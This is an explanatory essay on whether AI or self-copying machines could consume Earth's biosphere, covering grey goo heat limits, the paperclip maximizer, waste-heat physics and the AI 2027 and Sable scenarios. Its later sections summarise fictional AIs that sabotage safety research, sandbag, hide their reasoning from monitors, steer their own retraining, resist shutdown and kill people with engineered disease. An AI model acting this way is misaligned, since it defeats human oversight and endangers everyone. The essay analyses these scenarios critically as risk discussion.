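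The machines in The Matrix would get very little energy from people. A person at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat, so eight billion people would produce 0.8 terawatts, or about 4 per cent of the energy the world uses now. Morpheus says the human body produces more than 25,000 BTU of heat, but doesn't say over what period. A BTU is about 1,055 joules, so a resting person would take about three days to give off that much.

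Body heat is also hard to turn into electricity. An engine gets its power from a difference in temperature, and a body at 37°C is only 17 degrees warmer than a room at 20°C. The laws of thermodynamics limit such an engine to about 5 per cent efficiency. All of humanity would therefore provide at most 0.04 terawatts of electricity, about 1 per cent of what the world's power stations generate today, before subtracting the power the machines would need to run the pods and the simulation.

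A more basic objection is that people are not a source of energy. All the energy a body gives off comes from food, which the machines would have to supply, and they would get more energy by burning it. In the film, the machines liquefy the dead and feed them to the living, but an adult body contains only enough food energy to keep another adult alive for about two months. Each person would need a steady supply of corpses, and the machines would have to feed all of those people while they grew. The machines could not grow crops either, because the sky is black.

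Morpheus says that the machines combine human body heat with "a form of fusion", but if they have working fusion reactors, they don't need the people. The plot makes better sense in "Goliath", a short story that Neil Gaiman wrote to promote the film, because the machines there use human brains as computer components, and brains are good at computing. In that version, though, people are no longer fuel.

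People also did most of the damage to the planet in *The Matrix*. A permanently black sky would stop photosynthesis, killing almost every plant and then the animals that depend on plants. Some microbes would survive underground and around hot vents on the sea floor, where they live on chemical energy. The machines lost sunlight too, but they had other ways to get power.

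## Living things as raw material

A forest is poor fuel for a machine that could use sunlight, but the machine could build copies of itself from the forest's material. Each copy could gather more, so the machines would use up material faster as they multiplied. Most modern accounts of machines consuming the Earth depend on this idea. Philip K. Dick published an early version in 1955, although his machines dig up minerals and mostly leave living things alone.

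### Factories that can't stop

In Dick's short story, whose text appears in Fandom's *Autofac*, a planetwide network of automatic factories has kept people supplied since the early days of a war. Five years later the war is over and the survivors want to run industry themselves, but nobody remembers how to give the network orders. The network has already used up half a dozen basic minerals. The character O'Neill calls the factories "raw material-tropic", meaning they will search for ore as long as any is left.

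O'Neill and two other men smash a delivery, and the truck unloads an identical one. They pretend to be disgusted by the milk and write on the complaint form that it is "thoroughly pizzled". The factory can't interpret this, so it sends a machine to ask what they mean. The machine explains that the network will shut down only when its output duplicates production from somewhere else, but there is none because the network controls all the equipment. When people beat the machine to pieces, a repair team collects the parts and an exact duplicate comes through the door.

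The men do more damage by getting neighbouring factories to fight over scarce materials. But beneath the ruins of one factory, they find machinery sending out metal "seeds" that can each build a miniature factory elsewhere.

Dick later said he had wondered whether fully automated factories might develop a survival instinct like that of living things. The plot doesn't need one, because the factories have an order to produce and a shutdown rule that can never apply. They don't need to be clever either. The machine that comes about the milk says it is "not capable of conceptual thought". Like the robots in "With Folded Hands", the factories do harm by obeying their instructions, in this case by using up the planet's minerals. Weeds, insects and rats still live in the ruins left by the war.

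### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined a self-copying factory the size of a bacterium. It would use assemblers, machines that build objects by putting individual atoms in place. A system of assemblers that could build another system like itself would be a replicator. In a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, Drexler supposed that a replicator contained a billion atoms and could place a million per second. It would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium in good conditions. After ten hours, one replicator in a bottle of chemicals would have become 68 billion.

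Replicators in the bottle would soon run out of chemicals, so Drexler was more afraid of ones that could live outside it. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first study to put numbers on the danger. It quotes Drexler's warning that tough artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could also crowd out real ones. The replicators need not be grey or gooey, but Drexler liked the name "grey goo" because it emphasised that something able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than "a single species of crabgrass".

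According to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, the book gave the idea only two paragraphs and a footnote, but popular outlets soon amplified it. Michael Crichton used it in his novel *Prey* (2002), in which, according to University of Toronto Magazine, tiny flying robots infect people and cause them to melt.

Grey goo differs from an AI takeover because no human or machine has to be in charge. A replicator would need no more intelligence than a mould. Drexler worried about a laboratory accident, and an AI would matter to his scenario only if it built the replicators or prevented people from stopping them.

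### Fifty doublings

Suppose that someone releases one kilogram of replicators that can eat anything alive. After each doubling they weigh twice as much, so after fifty doublings they weigh:

2^50 × 1 kg ≈ 1.1 × 10^15 kg

One kilogram of self-replicating machines would have to double about fifty times to match the dry mass of all living things. That would take 14 hours at Drexler's doubling time of 1,000 seconds, about four years if the machines doubled every month, and fifty years if they doubled every year. The starting mass matters much less than the doubling time. Starting with a thousand times as many machines would save only ten doublings, and starting with a single microscopic machine would add about sixty.

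The damage would also be hard to notice until late. After forty of the fifty doublings, the replicators have eaten only a thousandth of the biosphere. If they still double every 1,000 seconds, they eat the rest in under three hours.

But the doubling time can't stay constant, because that would require every replicator to always have food within reach. In a colony that spreads from one place, the replicators in the middle soon run out of food, and only those at the edge can keep multiplying. If the edge advances at a steady speed, the colony's area grows with the square of its age. A ten-day-old colony then needs about four more days to double, and a hundred-day-old colony needs about forty-one. Wind could carry the replicators further, but Freitas estimated that they would still take about a month to cover the Earth from a single release. Ten thousand evenly spaced releases would cut this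 to six hours. Someone could arrange that deliberately, but it is unlikely to happen by accident.

Replicators also need the right ingredients. The designs Freitas examined are 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, compared with 0.2 per cent for the human body. Unless they were redesigned to use less, waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower. Freitas and Merkle add that a real replicator would probably wear out after making a limited number of copies.

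### How fast the Earth could lose the heat

Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, called the destruction of the biosphere by replicators "ecophagy", or the eating of an ecosystem. He thought the fastest plausible replicator might copy itself in 100 seconds. With no other limits, it could consume the biosphere in a little over two hours, but waste heat would slow it down a great deal.

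The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The power it radiates is:

P = 4πR²εσT⁴

Here R is the Earth's radius, T is its surface temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant, and ε measures how well the surface radiates. Because the radiated heat rises with the fourth power of the temperature, a surface that is 1 per cent warmer loses about 4 per cent more heat.

Freitas left out the greenhouse effect and started from a surface at 281 kelvins, or 8°C, which sunlight heats at a rate of 175,000 terawatts. Warming this surface by 4°C would let it shed roughly another 10,000 terawatts, or 10^16 watts, about five hundred times the rate at which people use energy. He also assumed that the replicators would give off 100 megajoules of heat for each kilogram they processed, based on Drexler's estimate for machines that nobody had designed to save energy. For a biosphere with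 a live weight of 5 × 10^15 kilograms, the total is 5 × 10^23 joules. At the rate that produces 4°C of warming, the time needed is:

5 × 10^23 J ÷ 10^16 W = 5 × 10^7 s

Freitas's best-known result comes from this. He found that ecophagy causing about 4°C of warming would take about 20 months. His figures for the last doubling show that replicators could work faster, but they would heat the planet more.

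| Average surface temperature | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 12°C | about 19 months |
| 27°C | about 4 months |
| 47°C | about 7 weeks |
| 100°C | about 12 days |

The heat limit would take effect very early. In one of Freitas's examples, replicators that can double every 100 seconds have to slow down once they have converted just 0.001 per cent of the biosphere, or the surface would warm above 27°C. The last 17 doublings then take about seven months, instead of less than half an hour at full speed.

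Freitas found it reassuring that fast replicators would produce heat that satellites could detect, and that replicators slow enough to avoid detection would need many years, during which plants could partly grow back. He called for constant infrared monitoring of the Earth's surface, research into defences, and a moratorium on building autonomous machines that forage and copy themselves.

The 20-month figure is probably too long. Freitas's replicators would give off 5 × 10^23 joules, which is more than they could get from their food. He estimated that the whole biosphere contains only about 10^23 joules, and more recent biomass estimates lower this to about 2 × 10^22. If the replicators burned most of what they ate and built copies from the rest, they could use up the biosphere while releasing only 2 × 10^22 joules, which would take about three weeks at 10,000 terawatts. Freitas acknowledged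 that chemical energy alone might not be enough to turn all living matter into machines, and that leftover carbon could end up in the air, where it would still be lost to the biosphere.

### Whether anyone could stop it

Freitas's readers disputed his conclusions within weeks. Hal Finney, a programmer quoted in Lorrey's *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), wrote that the 20-month scenario "just doesn't make sense", because people would eventually detect the replicators. He found a faster and hotter attack more plausible. On another mailing list, McCluskey (2000) doubted that all the heat would limit the replicators.

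Finney also thought that Freitas had matched sophisticated defenders against crude attackers. Freitas had imagined protecting the biosphere with about 10^21 tiny robots that would visit every plant and animal cell on Earth roughly once a year, but his attackers used energy less efficiently than green plants. Finney argued that replicators could have destroyed the world many times over before anyone could build such a defence, and Yudkowsky (2000) agreed.

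This is a serious objection, because the heat limit only gives people time to respond, and they still need an effective way to do so. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* repeats Freitas's view that effective defences are feasible but would take significant effort to develop. It also reports that Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, considered a global shield of this kind too dangerous to deploy. An early warning would be even less useful if an AI had already taken control of the world's satellites and factories.

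Drexler came to think grey goo was a distraction. With Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, he argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004) that useful nanotechnology doesn't need free-living replicators. Tiny machines could instead be fixed in place inside a factory, where they would depend on prepared chemicals and outside power and be unable to move around or feed on natural materials. The factory could still make parts for another factory, so production could grow exponentially without any machine that could survive in the wild. Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* explains that Drexler's early work focused on self-replication because he took biological cells as his model.

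Phoenix and Drexler thought that a dangerous replicator would be very difficult to build and that people would have little incentive to try. They were more worried about new weapons and an arms race. Freitas also thought that replicators able to eat the biosphere were highly unlikely to arise purely by accident. These arguments make a laboratory accident much less plausible, but they depend on what human engineers would find useful. An AI with other goals might find machines that feed themselves useful, if it could design them.

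### "Made out of atoms"

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known reason an AI might take living things apart. In a 2008 book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", he wrote that an AI would neither hate nor love you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He was discussing an AI that had already developed advanced nanotechnology. His sentence combines grey goo with instrumental convergence. As in grey goo, machines take everything apart, but they do it because a more intelligent system has a use for the material.

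In a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Nick Bostrom described the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom chose a silly goal to show that great intelligence need not come with sensible values.

Asking for a fixed number of paperclips would not reliably prevent this, as Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI with orders to make exactly one million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had succeeded, because it might have miscounted or its sensors might be faulty. Unless its goal included saving resources, it could keep building better equipment to count and recount its paperclips. As in "Autofac", the condition for stopping would never be met, in this case because the AI can't reach complete certainty. Designers could avoid the problem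 by building the AI to accept a 99.9 per cent chance of success and then switch itself off.

### What the atoms are worth

Yudkowsky's sentence is true, but it makes living things sound more useful as raw material than they are. A person contains about four grams of iron, enough for a few paperclips. Eight billion people contain about 32,000 tonnes, and the world's steelworks produce that much steel in about nine minutes.

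By Freitas's figures, the rock in the top kilometre of the Earth's land weighs about 4 × 10^20 kilograms, more than 300,000 times the dry mass of everything alive. Scraping three millimetres of rock off the continents would yield as much matter as dismantling the biosphere.

Carbon is the strongest reason to use living things as raw material, because it is scarce in rock. It makes up about 23 per cent of the human body by weight but only 0.03 per cent of the Earth's crust, so Freitas described biomass as "a valuable ore to be mined for carbon and energy". However, living things contain only about 5.5 × 10^14 kilograms of carbon. Freitas put the amount dissolved in the oceans at 3.8 × 10^16 kilograms, about seventy times as much, and estimated that coal contains another 1 to 2 × 10^16. Carbonate rocks such as limestone hold roughly 10^19 kilograms. Coal has a higher proportion of carbon than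 wood and also contains energy. Limestone is 12 per cent carbon but would take energy to process.

Living things are on the surface, so a crude replicator in a forest would reach the trees long before a coal seam. The scenario therefore makes most sense for machines that can't plan. An AI that could plan might use nearby living matter early on, but it would soon need to mine. A paperclip maximizer with no limit on its goal would eventually use the biosphere as well, because even a little extra material would make more paperclips. That argument depends on the AI seeking every last atom, which is a much stronger assumption than seeking a lot of them.

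The claim that an AI could destroy life is easier to defend if the AI competes with living things for resources than if it uses them as raw material. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom mentioned people's "conveniently located atoms", but also pointed out that people depend on many other local resources to survive. An AI could take the land, water or sunlight that living things need without having any use for their bodies.

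Two of Freitas's other scenarios show how this could happen. In the first, solar-powered replicators grow on bare rock, using elements such as silicon, aluminium and iron. Under ideal conditions, they would weigh as much as the biosphere after about 2.6 years, having converted the top centimetre of all the land on Earth. In the second, replicators float in the air and build themselves mainly from its gases. About 1.4 billion tonnes of them could shade the whole planet, using only 0.2 per cent of the carbon in the atmosphere. Both kinds of replicator could kill almost all the plants on land without having to consume any.

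### Planning permission

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, objects to an earlier part of the story. In September 2026 he ranked five ways AI might kill everyone and judged the paperclip scenario the second least likely. He argued in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* that the scenario "confuses intelligence with power". Turning the planet into paperclip factories would require planning permission. Even if the AI got permission, interest groups would go to court and environmental activists would block the bulldozers. Walsh compared the factories to data centres, which people increasingly oppose.

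But the thought experiment assumes an AI that can already overcome human resistance. Planning rules work because courts can punish builders who ignore them, and an AI that the police couldn't stop would have no reason to follow them. Bostrom's example is about what such an AI would do with its power, and Walsh is right that it leaves out how the AI would get that power. Anyone who uses the example as a forecast needs a separate argument for that.

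But companies keep building data centres despite the protests, because they expect to make money and many other people want what the centres provide. An AI's first factories might have human supporters for the same reasons. Opposition would probably grow as the factories spread, but by then the AI might have more money and more allies.

Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017) puts the player in the position of an AI that makes paperclips. The player begins by making one paperclip per click, then sets prices, buys machines and invests in the stock market. People trust the AI with more computing power as it becomes more successful, and it can earn further trust by curing cancer or male baldness. Later it turns the Earth into paperclips and sends self-copying probes into space to do the same with the rest of the universe. The game's account of how a useful machine might gain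 influence is fairly believable, but the step from influence to complete control is less believable because it relies on a fleet of hypnotic drones.

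## Life destroyed by industrial growth

An AI might wipe out life even if it had no use for living things. If it kept building factories, power stations and data centres, it would eventually take the land that plants grow on, or heat the planet until the plants died.

An AI that cared only about computing would still have a use for chips and electricity, and both depend on heavy industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw an analogy with mining in *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that human ancestors evolved above ground and had no interest in what lay a hundred metres below it, yet people now dig enormous pit mines because they want metal.

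### From special economic zones to the ice caps

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. The story has a "slowdown" ending, in which people stay in control, and a "race" ending, in which they lose control.

By September 2027, OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4 that does AI research better than any human. Its training has rewarded success at tasks much more reliably than honesty. Its goals are roughly to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it has almost no concern for people. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work. But a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. It then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is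 to make the world safe for Agent-4.

Agent-5 gains power without a coup, by giving officials such good advice that they let it manage more and more of the economy and the armed forces. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and governments waive regulations, which answers Toby Walsh's objection about planning permission. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month, and most of the new manufacturing capacity goes into building more capacity. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint replacement, Consensus-1. It serves the goals of the AIs that designed it, though people think it will keep the peace between the two countries. Consensus-1 also cures most diseases and ends poverty, and almost everyone stops worrying.

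By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the original zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months Consensus-1 builds around people, covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. Then it decides that people are too much of an obstacle, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. By 2035 it has launched trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the Sun, and data centres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth. All that remains of the old plants and animals is their genomes and brain scans, stored in a memory bank.

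The people in this story die in a deliberate attack, so industrial growth kills only the rest of life. The story covers this only briefly and doesn't explain what happens to the forests or to the fish beneath the floating factories. An AI that covers the planet with data centres has no obvious need to sterilise the rock below them, so many of the microbes deep underground would probably survive until something dug them up.

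The authors estimate that a fully autonomous robot economy would at first double in about a year, compared with about twenty years for the human economy. They note that a car factory already makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, and that plants and insects can double in weeks. At the fastest growth they think possible, the robot economy would resemble an indigestible alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months.

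The 2030 date is hard to reach even with their own figures. They say that economic growth in their story speeds up about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, which would shorten the doubling time from twenty years to eight months. Industry would then grow about fivefold between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2030. Towns, roads and factories cover roughly 1 per cent of the world's land today, so even if the robots started with everything people have built, their industry would cover only about 5 per cent by then. At the same pace, they would run out of land in 2033.

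A three-year delay doesn't help the forests much. A better objection is that no economy has ever doubled in eight months. A factory can't copy itself unless mines, ports and power lines grow just as fast, and the slowest of them would limit the growth of the rest.

The starting date has moved too. In a November 2025 note, the *AI 2027* team explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do whatever people can. Their median estimates were somewhat later even when they published. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the first author, was by then saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty, and the team has continued to update its forecasts. A later start would also delay the factories, but it wouldn't change the reasons for building them.

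### Sable and the boiling oceans

In the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about a company called Galvanic and its new AI, Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Galvanic tests Sable by running it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours. The company wants it to solve hard math problems, but Sable spends most of the time improving how it thinks. It ends up reasoning in an internal language that Galvanic's monitoring software can't interpret.

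Sable knows the company will retrain it on its answers, so it chooses thoughts that the training will reinforce in every future copy. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved math problem, but holds back. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's explanation that a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants".

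Galvanic then sells Sable to other companies, and the copies of Sable start to cooperate. They steal Sable's files from Galvanic and get chips to run them on. They also earn money as remote workers, recruit lonely people and sabotage rival AI projects. Sable can't yet survive without humans, because they run the power stations and chip factories, so it releases an engineered disease that kills a tenth of the population within six months and leaves the rest dependent on AI for treatment. Robots replace the workers who die, so Sable avoids the mistake that doomed Čapek's robots.

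Three years after it emerges from the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to make itself more intelligent, which it does repeatedly. It designs tiny factories that build copies of themselves from common elements such as carbon and nitrogen, doubling in number perhaps once an hour. The factories produce fusion reactors until the main limit on building more is the heat they give off. Sable lets the Earth warm and boils the oceans, using the water as coolant for a burst of power. If any people are still alive, the heat kills them, or they starve when solar collectors destroy their crops or panels around the Sun block its light. Finally, Sable turns the Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and space probes.

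On the book's website, in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this their best guess at what is physically possible. They admit that the individual technologies are speculative. For the oceans, they refer readers to Robert Freitas's study of replicators that eat the biosphere. Freitas thought heat would limit the replicators' speed and give people time to respond. In the story, Sable has already defeated everyone who might respond, and it tolerates a hot planet.

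They are more definite about the general outcome. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* argues that a rush to build machines more intelligent than people would most likely end in human extinction, because an AI "consumes the Earth for resources" to serve some goal of its own. They don't mean the book's title as a claim of complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save the friend.

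### A ruin or a building site

Films usually show a dead Earth as a ruin. In *9* (2009), a dictator takes over a scientist's thinking machine and has it make weapons. The machine turns on people and uses poison gas, which also kills all other living things. A few machines remain in a wrecked city, where they hunt the scientist's rag dolls.

In *Oblivion* (2013), Earth is mostly desert. An alien machine called the Tet has destroyed the Moon, and the resulting earthquakes and floods have wrecked the surface. Enormous rigs now pump up seawater for fusion fuel. But the hero has a cabin beside a lake in a green valley, and other people are hiding underground. More life survives in this film than in *9*, where life has to start again from microbes in the rain.

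A war might leave the Earth in ruins, but an AI that wants resources would have little reason to stop there, because it could still use the empty land. The Earth at the end of *AI 2027* is crowded. It isn't strictly lifeless, because the AI has bred human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything it does. *AI 2027* compares these creatures to corgis and humans to wolves. In the Sable story, the Earth no longer exists as a planet. Of the four endings, the one in *9*, where the machine was a weapon, comes closest to the popular picture of a silent, barren world.

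### How much heat the Earth can take

Boiling the oceans sounds like an exaggeration, but it is possible to work out how much energy it would take. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface and over day and night, and it radiates the same amount into space. Its average surface temperature is about 288 kelvins, or 15°C. Suppose that an AI adds heat from nuclear reactors, and that the greenhouse effect continues to trap the same fraction of the heat leaving the surface. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so at 373 kelvins, or 100°C, the Earth would radiate:

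240 W/m² × (373 ÷ 288)⁴ ≈ 675 W/m²

For Earth to reach 100°C, the machines would have to add 435 watts per square metre to the 240 that sunlight would still provide. Balbi and Lingam (2024) estimate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that all the energy people use today adds about 0.04 watts per square metre. The machines would therefore have to use about 11,000 times as much energy as people do today, which is between 13 and 14 doublings.

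The greenhouse effect would strengthen, though, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, explain that this eventually limits how much heat the planet can lose. Once the atmosphere is mostly steam, the heat that reaches space comes from a high layer whose temperature no longer depends on the surface. A hotter surface adds steam below that layer but doesn't increase the heat the planet radiates. If the planet continues to take in more heat than it can lose, it warms until the oceans have evaporated and the surface reaches about 1,400 kelvins. At that temperature, heat can escape at wavelengths that water vapour lets through, but no life would be left.

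Goldblatt and Watson cite calculations that put the limit at 290 and 310 watts per square metre. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) uses a range of 280 to 310, and *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) mentions an estimate of 276. Heat from inside a planet counts towards the limit in the same way as sunlight, so heat from reactors should too. An extra 40 to 70 watts per square metre, about 1,000 to 1,750 times today's energy use, would probably be enough to reach the limit. The machines would produce that much heat after 10 or 11 doublings, about three fewer than it takes to reach 100°C in the simpler calculation.

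How long that takes depends almost entirely on how fast energy use grows.

| Growth in energy use | Time to the runaway threshold | Time to 100°C, greenhouse effect fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% a year, the average from 1964 to 2024 | 320 to 350 years | about 430 years |
| 15% a year | about 50 years | just over 60 years |
| Doubling every year | 10 to 11 years | 13 to 14 years |

The threshold is uncertain. Goldblatt and Watson warn that scientists poorly understand clouds in a hot, steamy atmosphere, and that an atmosphere containing gases besides water vapor, like the Earth's, can temporarily radiate more than the limit. But if the true threshold were twice as high, the machines would need only one more doubling to reach it.

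People worried about waste heat long before they worried about AI. Balbi and Lingam quote the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who calculated in the 1960s that, at the growth rates of his day, heat from human activity would rival the heat from the Sun in less than two hundred years.

### Why the sea would make a good coolant

Even at 100°C, the oceans wouldn't boil away. Goldblatt and Watson point out that the steam would roughly double the air pressure, which would raise the boiling point, as in a pressure cooker. Some of the ocean would stay liquid up to 374°C (647 K).

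Boiling away all the seawater would take roughly 4 × 10^27 joules. At 435 watts per square metre, this would take more than 500 years, even if no heat escaped into space. To do it in a year, Sable would need about six million times the power that people use now. That is about 23 doublings of today's power use, which would take less than a day at one doubling an hour, if Sable could find the materials that quickly.

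An AI powered by fusion would have trouble getting rid of its heat long before it ran out of fuel. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that fusing all the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in the oceans would release 1.6 × 10^31 joules. That is about 4,000 times the energy needed to boil the oceans. If an AI burned the deuterium fast enough to add 435 watts per square metre, the supply would last two million years.

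This makes the sea useful to an AI in a hurry. The planet can radiate heat only at a limited rate, but the water can absorb heat much faster for a short time, so the reactors could run well above the long-term limit until the oceans were gone. The book's physics is reasonable here if the tiny factories are possible.

It is less clear why Sable would be in such a hurry. According to the book, the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so Sable loses some of their resources with every delay. But this happens over billions of years, and an AI that spent a few decades moving its reactors into space would lose only a tiny fraction of what it could reach. It would also keep a cool planet, where engines and computers work more efficiently. Sable boils the oceans anyway because it places no value on them, so even a tiny gain is worth having. An AI that pursues such tiny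 gains, like a paperclip maximizer that wants every last atom, is a much stronger assumption than an AI that wants to grow.

Solar power would do its damage differently. In Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, running computers on sun or wind counts as safe for the Earth's heat balance because it only redirects energy that has already arrived. Balbi and Lingam add a complication, which is that solar panels are dark and absorb light that the ground would have reflected. The extra heat is:

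Q = P × (A − Aₛ) ÷ (1 − Aₛ)

Here P is the sunlight that the panels absorb, A is the fraction that the planet would reflect without them, and Aₛ is the fraction that the panels reflect. Balbi and Lingam apply the formula to a whole planet, but it also gives a rough idea for a single place. If panels reflect 10 per cent of the light and grassland reflects 20 per cent, about a tenth of the sunlight the panels absorb is extra heat. On snow that reflects 80 per cent, the share is more than three quarters. Consensus-1's panels on the ice caps would therefore warm the planet far more than its panels on the prairies, for the same amount of power.

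Solar panels over all the land would kill the plants by leaving them in the dark. They would produce at most about 6,000 terawatts, three hundred times what people use now. But panels probably couldn't boil the sea. The Earth's surface reflects only about 23 watts per square metre back into space, because clouds and air do most of the reflecting, so even perfectly black panels everywhere couldn't add more heat than that.

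### Whether AI is already overheating the planet

Several preprints from 2026 give much earlier dates. Nachtrieb and Smith find that growth of 15 per cent a year would bring the surface to 100°C in 67 years, compared with about a thousand years at 1 per cent. They calculate that this would take about 22,000 times today's energy use, leaving out the greenhouse effect. Including it would halve that figure, but at 15 per cent growth the date would come only about five years sooner.

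A bigger problem is that Nachtrieb and Smith apply growth of 15 per cent a year to the world's entire energy use, when only data centres have been growing that fast. Data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly a four-hundredth of all its energy. At 15 per cent a year, they would need forty years to reach the world's current energy use, and the sixty or so years to 100°C would start only then. Nachtrieb and Smith list reasons why the growth might slow, including expensive electricity and more efficient chips. They expect the industry to respond by collecting solar power in space, which is a business interest of Smith's employer, the rocket company Blue Origin.

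The most alarming claim is in Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, which warns that the Earth will cross critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years. They assume that the planet can warm by another 0.3°C before it reaches the 1.5°C threshold, and that each degree takes 4.76 × 10^23 joules. They then divide by the heat that the Earth is gaining each year:

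1.42 × 10^23 J ÷ 2.19 × 10^22 J per year ≈ 6.5 years

None of these numbers has anything to do with AI. The heat the Earth is gaining is mostly heat from the sun, trapped by greenhouse gases. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that heat from AI is "currently a minor factor", and they describe the 6.5-year path as one without AI's involvement. Data centres release about 1.6 × 10^18 joules a year, so their heat alone would take around 90,000 years to use up the same margin. Crossing 1.5°C would be serious, but Zhu and Zhu don't demonstrate their claim that it would cause the whole ecosystem to collapse at once.

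Balbi and Lingam put the warming effect of human greenhouse gases at 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times that of all waste heat. For now, the carbon dioxide from an AI company's power stations is a bigger climate concern than the heat from its servers.

### Disagreements over the two stories

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in a July 2025 response to *AI 2027* that the most powerful AI in the story has astonishing abilities while everyone else's defences stay much as they are now. If AI can cure most diseases by 2029, people should also be able to filter the air in their buildings, detect new germs early and produce vaccines very quickly. The attack in 2030 would then be much less likely to kill everyone.

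In the story, though, Consensus-1 has already captured the governments and armies that would run those defences. The Chinese AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing but makes a deal instead of warning anyone. Buterin's argument is therefore strongest if some capable AI systems stay under the control of people who don't trust the leading AI, and if those systems wouldn't do better by joining it. Better air filters also wouldn't stop the factories from spreading, so people who survived the disease could still lose their farmland to them.

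Others hope that an AI would leave the Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so many more resources. Yudkowsky replied in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, which is about the same fraction as $77 is of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's wealth. Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't give up that sunlight just because the loss would be small, as Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. But rich people do give away far more than a billionth of their money to causes they care about slightly. An AI with even a faint concern for living things could spare them at little loss to itself, so the disagreement is about whether it would have any concern at all.

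Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, praised much of the book in a review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, but called the Sable chapters "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He particularly disliked Sable's ability to think much better when it runs on more chips at once, because it allows a single AI to become dangerous overnight. He found it more plausible that companies would gradually hand the economy over to AI because doing so was profitable.

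Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* that they wanted to show an especially slow and comprehensible version of events. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself, and skipped most of the plot. AI in Context's video retelling replaced the special scaling ability with many separate copies of a more ordinary model. The early chapters therefore don't need the invention that bothered Alexander, though that doesn't make the boiling oceans any more likely.

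Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a more general complaint in "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", which is on the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* They object that the book relies heavily on parables and that its theory predicts very little that anyone could check before the disaster.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the details of the Sable story are illustrations and that their only real prediction is that humanity would lose. They compare this to playing chess against the program Stockfish, where you can't predict the moves but can be confident of the result. That is a fair reason not to worry about whether each plot twist is realistic. However, people are confident about Stockfish because they have watched it win many games, and there is no such record for a superintelligence. An AI would also start at a disadvantage, with people in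 charge of the power stations, whereas both sides in chess start with equal pieces.

The industrial part of *AI 2027*'s story is easier to check than the takeover. If AI systems became much better than people at engineering but robot production still took years to double, *AI 2027* would be wrong about how quickly machines could fill the planet, even if it were right about who ended up in charge.

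## What experts think could happen

Most researchers who warn about AI describe ways in which people could die out or permanently lose control. They don't predict a lifeless Earth, and they say little about what would happen to other species. A minority, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, do expect AI to use up the planet.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' fears into two broad kinds. People might use very powerful AI as a weapon, or they might lose control of it. Losing control could mean that a single AI decides to kill everyone, or that thousands of businesses hand their work to machines until most people can no longer afford to eat.

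### Who would intend the killing

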